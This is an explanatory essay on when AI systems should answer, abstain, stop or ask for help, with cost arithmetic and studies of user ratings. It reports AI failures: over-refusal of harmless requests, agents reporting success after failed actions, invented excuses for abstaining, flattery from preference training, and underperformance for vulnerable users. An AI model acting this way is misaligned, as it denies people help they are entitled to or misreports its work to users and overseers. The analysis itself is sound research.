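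Suppose it costs $1 of an employee's time to confirm a step, the agent gets 2% of such steps wrong, and the employee catches 90% of those errors. Each check then prevents 1.8% of the possible loss on average, so it is worth making if a mistake costs more than about $56. Checking a $500 refund saves $9 on average, while checking a draft that costs $2 to fix saves less than 4 cents. In a 50-step task with three irreversible steps, confirming only those three costs $3 instead of $50. The employee also gets fewer requests, and may stop reading them if there are too many. These numbers are invented, and neither the Princeton study nor Thinkingbox measured how many errors such confirmations prevent.

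In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues attributed 80% of failed runs, on average, mainly to trouble with tools. The agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent's change to a record went through but was the wrong change. Many failed runs ended normally, so a check that looks only for error messages, or relies on the agent's closing report, would miss them. A better check reads the record back from the database and compares it with the customer's request.

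The operator can also have the agent prepare its changes as a draft that takes effect only after passing a check. Failed attempts do no harm, and the agent can try again. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of Thinkingbox tasks in a single run and 89.4% at least once in 20 runs. With a perfect checker, drafts would let it reach the higher figure, using up to 20 times the compute. Without drafts, retries are not harmless for an agent whose actions have real side effects, as *APIFlow-Bench* notes.

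How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Princeton's *Key Findings* distinguishes assistants, whose output a person reviews, from agents that act unattended. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be useful because a programmer reads each suggestion, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that manages a database by itself.

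### Stopping and reporting partial work

An agent that gets stuck can still hand over what it has finished. Suppose it has to total 20 invoices and can't read two of them. A correct total is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a list of the 18 readable invoices with the two gaps marked is worth 0.6. The agent should guess the missing figures only if it is more than 90% sure of them. If the partial list were worth nothing, the threshold would be 75%.

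An agent that stops partway through a task can leave a customer worse off than if it had never started, for example by cancelling their old flight without booking the new one. The agent should confirm that the new seat is available before it cancels anything. If it still can't finish the booking, it should report every change it has made so that a person can finish the job or reverse it.

Current agents often fail to recognise when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents working through a multi-stage analysis go ahead, divert or stop when they should. On tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents didn't get any task right on all three attempts, and the best did so on 11% of them. Results for stopping varied more. GPT-6 Astra was steady across attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable at stopping but steadier at going ahead, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.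 Operators shouldn't leave the decision entirely to the agent, and can add fixed limits, such as handing the task to a person after three failed tool calls.

### Asking for help

The best evidence for any of these choices concerns asking for help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared several ways to deal with unclear instructions on OSWorld. In one, they rewrote the instructions before the agent started to state exactly what counted as success. In two others, the agent could retry up to five times after a simulated user either told it only that it had failed or explained what had gone wrong. The table gives pass^3.

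| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions, no retries | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, clear instructions at the start worked slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation. Asking a question before the agent begins can therefore save a good deal of compute. Kimi 2.5 gained much more from retries, especially with an explanation.

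Asking also takes up the user's time. On a single run, clearer instructions raised GPT-5's success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%. With λ at 3, turning a failure into a success adds 4 points, so the improvement adds about 0.42 points per task. Asking one question before every task is worthwhile if it inconveniences the user by less than that.

A real user would probably help less than these results suggest. The researchers used the grading script to write the clearer instructions, and their simulated user could see the grading results, so it always knew when the agent had failed. A customer might not discover a wrong booking until the day of the flight.

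## What users want, and when abstaining is the wrong choice

Every method for making a system more reliable leaves some people without an answer they asked for. Their reactions affect which products succeed. Those reactions also affect how readily future models abstain, because developers train models on people's ratings.

### Reactions to "I am unable to answer"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared how people feel about right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with an AI system's replies. The questions concerned everyday beliefs, such as what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, half of them deliberately false. Four of the five groups also saw abstentions, which said "I am unable to answer that question." In two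 of those groups the system added a reason, either that it hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. (The paper calls these replies refusals, but none had anything to do with harm.)

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. At the end they rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness.

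| Abstentions among the 18 replies | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 |
| 2, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| 2, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| 4, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| 4, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

In every group that saw abstentions, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions. They had some idea which answers were wrong, since they rated the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 out of 5 and that of right answers at about 3.9.

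If an abstention counts as 0 and a right answer as 1, these ratings value a wrong answer at between 0.58 and 0.71, depending on the group, so the implied error penalty λ is negative. A system optimized only for these ratings would answer every question, even when it was certain to be wrong.

Giving a reason helped when the system abstained twice, but abstentions still scored more than a point below wrong answers. When the system abstained four times, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

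However, the experiment leaves out the main benefit of abstaining. The first group saw nine right and nine wrong answers, and the others saw eight of each or seven of each, so the system abstained at random and half its answers were wrong in every group. Nahar and colleagues found that people didn't consider an abstaining system's answers more accurate, and concluded that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement. But the abstaining systems' answers weren't more accurate, so there was no good judgement to recognise. To test calibrated abstention, the researchers would have to replace only wrong answers with abstentions.

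The questions may also have lowered the ratings, because the researchers left out obscure topics. People expect a chatbot to know whether tap water is safe to drink, but they might be more forgiving if it didn't know an obscure birthday. Also, nobody in the study lost anything by believing a false answer.

People disliked individual abstentions, but this barely affected their ratings of the whole system. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Similarly, earlier research on classifiers, which Nahar and colleagues summarize, found that people rated a system that withheld its uncertain predictions as no less competent or trustworthy than one that made every prediction.

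Participants with a high need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity, did mind when a system abstained. The researchers measured this need with six questions. Among people one standard deviation above the average, the system that never abstained scored 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average.

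### What people say and what they do

When people talk about AI in general, they complain about errors more than about caution. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025, and software built on Claude sorted their answers. Asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, 26.7% mentioned unreliability, more than any other concern. This category covers invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking AI output. Excessive restriction came up in 11.7% of interviews, and AI that is too agreeable in 10.8%.

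Much of the concern about unreliability came from experience. Across the whole interview, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had seen it happen. Only 22% described AI as a help with decisions. Nearly half of lawyers had encountered unreliable AI, although lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits.

We can't use the survey to set λ, because no respondent had to choose between a wrong answer and no answer. Complaints about restriction were mostly about safety filters and paternalism, rather than models abstaining when uncertain. The respondents were also active Claude users, who had already found AI useful enough to keep using it.

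People's general opinions can differ from their ratings of particular replies, even within one study. After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. The average was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral, although participants had just rated wrong answers far above abstentions. Their average rating for the claim that refusing is more ethical than risking false information was 4.12, but the paper marks this item as reverse-coded, so it is unclear whether this means strong agreement or strong disagreement.

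Ratings also don't show how people act on a system's answers, which two earlier experiments tested. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were correct. A few confident mistakes damaged people's trust and their results, and both recovered very slowly.

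People may rate a wrong answer above an abstention when they first read it, but act on the system's answers less once they have seen it fail. A company that looks only at ratings of single replies will miss that later drop in reliance.

### How preference training rewards guessing

Many developers train on exactly those ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, a model writes two replies to a question and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

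P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then makes replies with high scores more likely.

Suppose people prefer a right answer over "I don't know" 90% of the time, and a wrong answer over "I don't know" 70% of the time because it looks plausible. If each answer's score is the log-odds that people prefer it over "I don't know", which scores 0, the right answer scores 2.20 and the wrong one 0.85. Since both score above 0, a model trained on these scores learns to guess.

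If the raters checked the facts and preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer 80% of the time, the wrong answer would score −1.39. λ would then be 1.39/2.20, or 0.63, and the model should answer whenever it is more than 39% sure. Checking helps, but the penalty stays low because a vote records which reply the rater preferred, not by how much. To reach a λ of 3 in this example, people would have to choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer 729 times out of 730. If they chose the wrong answer once in a hundred times, λ would be only about 2.1. A developer who wants a heavy penalty for errors therefore has to set it directly, as TruthRL does, rather than rely on votes.

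Users also tend to be more satisfied with replies that seem confident. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to estimate how confident the AI was in each reply. These estimates correlated with satisfaction at 0.56 over all replies and 0.51 over wrong answers alone. Perceived confidence may raise satisfaction, or people may assume that a system is confident because they like its answer. The researchers argue that preference training could teach models to guess, but they didn't train a model to test this.

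Training on user feedback can make a model's behaviour worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in trials with users before its release.

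Public leaderboards create similar pressure. On LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In the same month, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. That version gave long, chatty replies and took second place, while the public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena now adjusts its rankings for length and formatting. This reduces the advantage of long answers but not of confident wrong ones, because most voters don't look up the facts. Declining to answer also loses votes. Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Pasch that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds, although people may judge an honest "I don't know" less harshly.

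OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimizing replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. To keep that commitment, the company needs some measure of benefit other than immediate approval. It could, for example, ask people to rate an answer again a week later, after they have used it.

### The case for answering

Some developers would argue that a system should usually answer even when it is unsure, because users can check its answers and even a guess often helps. If the system abstains, users turn to worse sources and eventually leave for a product that answers.

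Nahar and colleagues' results partly support the claim about checking, since people rated wrong answers as less accurate. But the average wrong answer still scored slightly above the middle of the scale, on everyday topics where people already had some knowledge. Errors are harder to detect when users ask because they don't know the answer. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice. An owner who didn't know the law had little chance of noticing the error. In another study that Nahar and colleagues describe, an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and people accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases.

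Checking also takes time. Suppose a researcher needs three minutes to check an answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, each error found takes an hour of checking on average, and if 1% are wrong, it takes five hours. If a caught error counts as 0, a check that always finds errors is worth making only when it costs less than

(1 − p) × λ

where p is the chance that the answer is right. With λ at 3, that limit is 0.15 points at 95% accuracy and 0.03 at 99%. This is one reason why people may stop checking a more accurate system, as described earlier.

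In Anthropic's survey, half of the respondents said that AI saves time or could, while 18% described gains that proved illusory, for example because the output needed checking. Almost all of the 18% had seen this themselves. One American said that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a "permanent 'fact-check tax'".

A system can reduce the time users spend checking without withholding any answers. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the system marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones, the researcher can find those 8 errors in an hour by checking only the marked answers. Checking all 100 would take five hours and find only 2 more. The argument that people can check answers themselves is therefore much stronger when the system marks the doubtful ones.

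Some users report that a model's guesses helped them. A freelancer in the United States told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude had pieced together a medical history and led to the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A doctor whose painful symptoms at night had puzzled local neurologists said that AI had helped find two scientific studies about a neurological disorder. In both cases the model offered a possibility that someone could test before relying on it. A wrong suggestion would have wasted an appointment or an hour of reading, so λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, was low. The penalty would be far higher if the same guess were presented as a diagnosis to someone with no doctor. Both accounts also come from people for whom the guess worked, so they don't show how often such guesses fail. Labelling a guess "one possibility to raise with your doctor" keeps most of the benefit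 and makes a wrong guess less dangerous.

What happens after an abstention depends on where the user goes next. Another source works like the search tool described earlier. If that source is right with probability f and using it costs the user nothing, the same rule becomes

answer if p > f

If the user will act on some answer in any case, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the user's alternative, no matter how large the error penalty λ is. A student in India told the interviewer that a professor with 60 students takes few questions, while AI is available at 2 a.m. If the student would otherwise rely on a forum that is right 50% of the time, a model with 60% confidence should answer, even if λ is 9.

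The rule assumes that people would believe both sources equally and couldn't wait. If the professor will answer on Monday and is right 95% of the time, a model that is 60% sure should send the student to the professor. Neither the survey nor Nahar and colleagues' experiment recorded where people went after an abstention, so the size of this effect is unknown. A system can influence where people go by naming a better source when it abstains.

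Nahar and colleagues found no clear drop in ratings of the whole system, even when it abstained on 22% of questions. The ratings included a question about using the system again, so this is some evidence against Wei Xing's prediction, described earlier, that users would soon leave a chatbot that abstained on 30% of queries. But the experiment lasted about 17 minutes, and participants couldn't easily switch to a competing product. The betting experiment suggests that confident errors also reduce users' trust. A company may overestimate the loss from abstaining, because it notices a user who leaves after an abstention sooner than one who gradually stops relying on its answers.

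### Readers' attention

People who read AI output also have limited time. When writing takes almost no effort, reading and judging the result becomes the bottleneck. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, capped submissions to its 2027 edition at five per author after AI made papers much easier to write.

Software has a close parallel in curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports described real flaws. If each report takes an hour to examine, the volunteers spend about 20 hours per real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless ones, often written with AI.

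The payments encouraged guessing, as a test that scores only accuracy does, because a correct report earned money and a false one lost nothing. Ending the payments removed the reward for a lucky guess. Under STOC's cap, by contrast, each weak paper takes a place that the author could have given to a better one. An author with twelve papers must choose the five most likely to succeed, which is selective prediction with a fixed maximum coverage.

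Operators can apply the same limit to an AI system that produces warnings, suggestions or bug reports. Suppose a tool finds 100 possible bugs and ranks them by confidence. The first 10 include 7 real bugs, and the other 90 include 8. If each report takes an hour to check, the team spends about 1.4 hours per real bug on the first 10 and more than 11 on the rest. A team with ten hours a week should have the tool send only the top ten, even though that leaves eight real bugs unreported. The team could check the rest before a major release, when a missed bug would do more damage.

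### What developers' rules ask for

Several developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, which handle uncertainty differently. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of intended behaviour, treats expressing uncertainty mainly as a way to limit the damage from mistakes. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists methods that include "expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds, and providing users with the information they need". The first version, from May 2024, also ranked outcomes, placing no answer below a hedged right answer and above any wrong one. This ranking fits the scoring rule used here for any positive λ.

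The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec don't all have the same force. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline, while avoiding factual errors and not lying were user-level rules. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them. If a user obviously wants one-word answers, for example, the model may drop the hedge, but it still shouldn't state something false. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure whether models follow such rules.

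Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The constitution gives more weight to the harm of not helping than OpenAI's passage on errors does, and it treats excessive caution as a real risk rather than a safe default. If Claude can't do a task as specified, it may say so, but it shouldn't hand over weaker work while pretending it's the best it can do.

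Microsoft's rules put more emphasis on control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training.

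Suppose the agent from the earlier invoice example can't read two of its 20 invoices because they are in a folder it has no permission to open. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should leave the folder alone, even if that means failing. Anthropic's constitution would let it total the other 18 if it makes the gap clear, and under OpenAI's text it should give the user the information needed to decide what to do next. An agent can satisfy all three by reporting a partial total and listing the two missing invoices. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's document states how confident a model should be before it answers, so the operator still has to choose λ.

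### When abstaining is the mistake

Over-refusal, declining a request that the system could and should have fulfilled, often accompanies a low error rate. Nahar and colleagues cite HalluLens, a set of hallucination tests. In one of its factual tasks, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but it also declined 56.77% of the questions it should have answered. With λ at 3, a model that is 95% sure gives up an average of 0.8 points each time it abstains, so unnecessary abstentions can lose more points than the errors they prevent would have.

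Models can also refuse too often on grounds of harm. In another benchmark that Nahar and colleagues mention, Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, fully refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. The Apple model described earlier refused to summarize 18% of harmless texts. To fix this, a developer has to test the safety filter on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since a confidence threshold has no effect on the filter.

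A system also should not claim an inability it doesn't have. Every abstention in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did this. The researchers had a verified right answer to every question, written by the same models with the answer key in their prompt, and they assigned the reasons for abstaining in advance. Those invented reasons still raised satisfaction with infrequent abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. Training on ratings could therefore teach a model to make up excuses. Real software gives false reasons too. In the case from Apple's developer site, the system warned about unsafe content when its safety filter was missing a file.

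If a system abstains because its search tool is down but tells the user that no information exists, the user will stop looking when they could have tried again in an hour. Software should take the reason it gives from a recorded cause, such as a failed search or a score below the threshold, and give no reason if no cause was recorded.

A model can also decline to answer some users more often than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before each question. Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, declined nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

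A confidence threshold can have the same effect without any information about the user. Suppose a chatbot is equally accurate in English and Swahili, but its confidence scores run 15 points lower in Swahili. With a threshold of 75%, it would give an English answer that scores 80% but withhold the equivalent Swahili answer, which scores 65%. Overall coverage and risk would not show this, so a tester should report both for each language or user group and recalibrate the scores where they differ. The people who lose answers this way may also have fewer good alternatives, which lowers f in the rule above and makes answering more valuable for them.

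In an emergency, doing nothing can be as harmful as doing the wrong thing, and there may be no time to find another source. Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) asked four voice assistants for help with resuscitating someone whose heart had stopped. Fewer than a third of the replies advised calling emergency services, and even fewer gave spoken instructions. Those assistants were much less capable than current chatbots, but a modern model can fail in the same way if it declines every medical question it isn't sure about.

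One question in Nahar and colleagues' experiment was how to stop someone choking during a seizure. "I am unable to answer that question" would be a poor reply, and the common advice to put something in the person's mouth is dangerous. A system that is unsure of the details can still give the advice it is sure of: call for help, turn the person on their side and keep their mouth clear.
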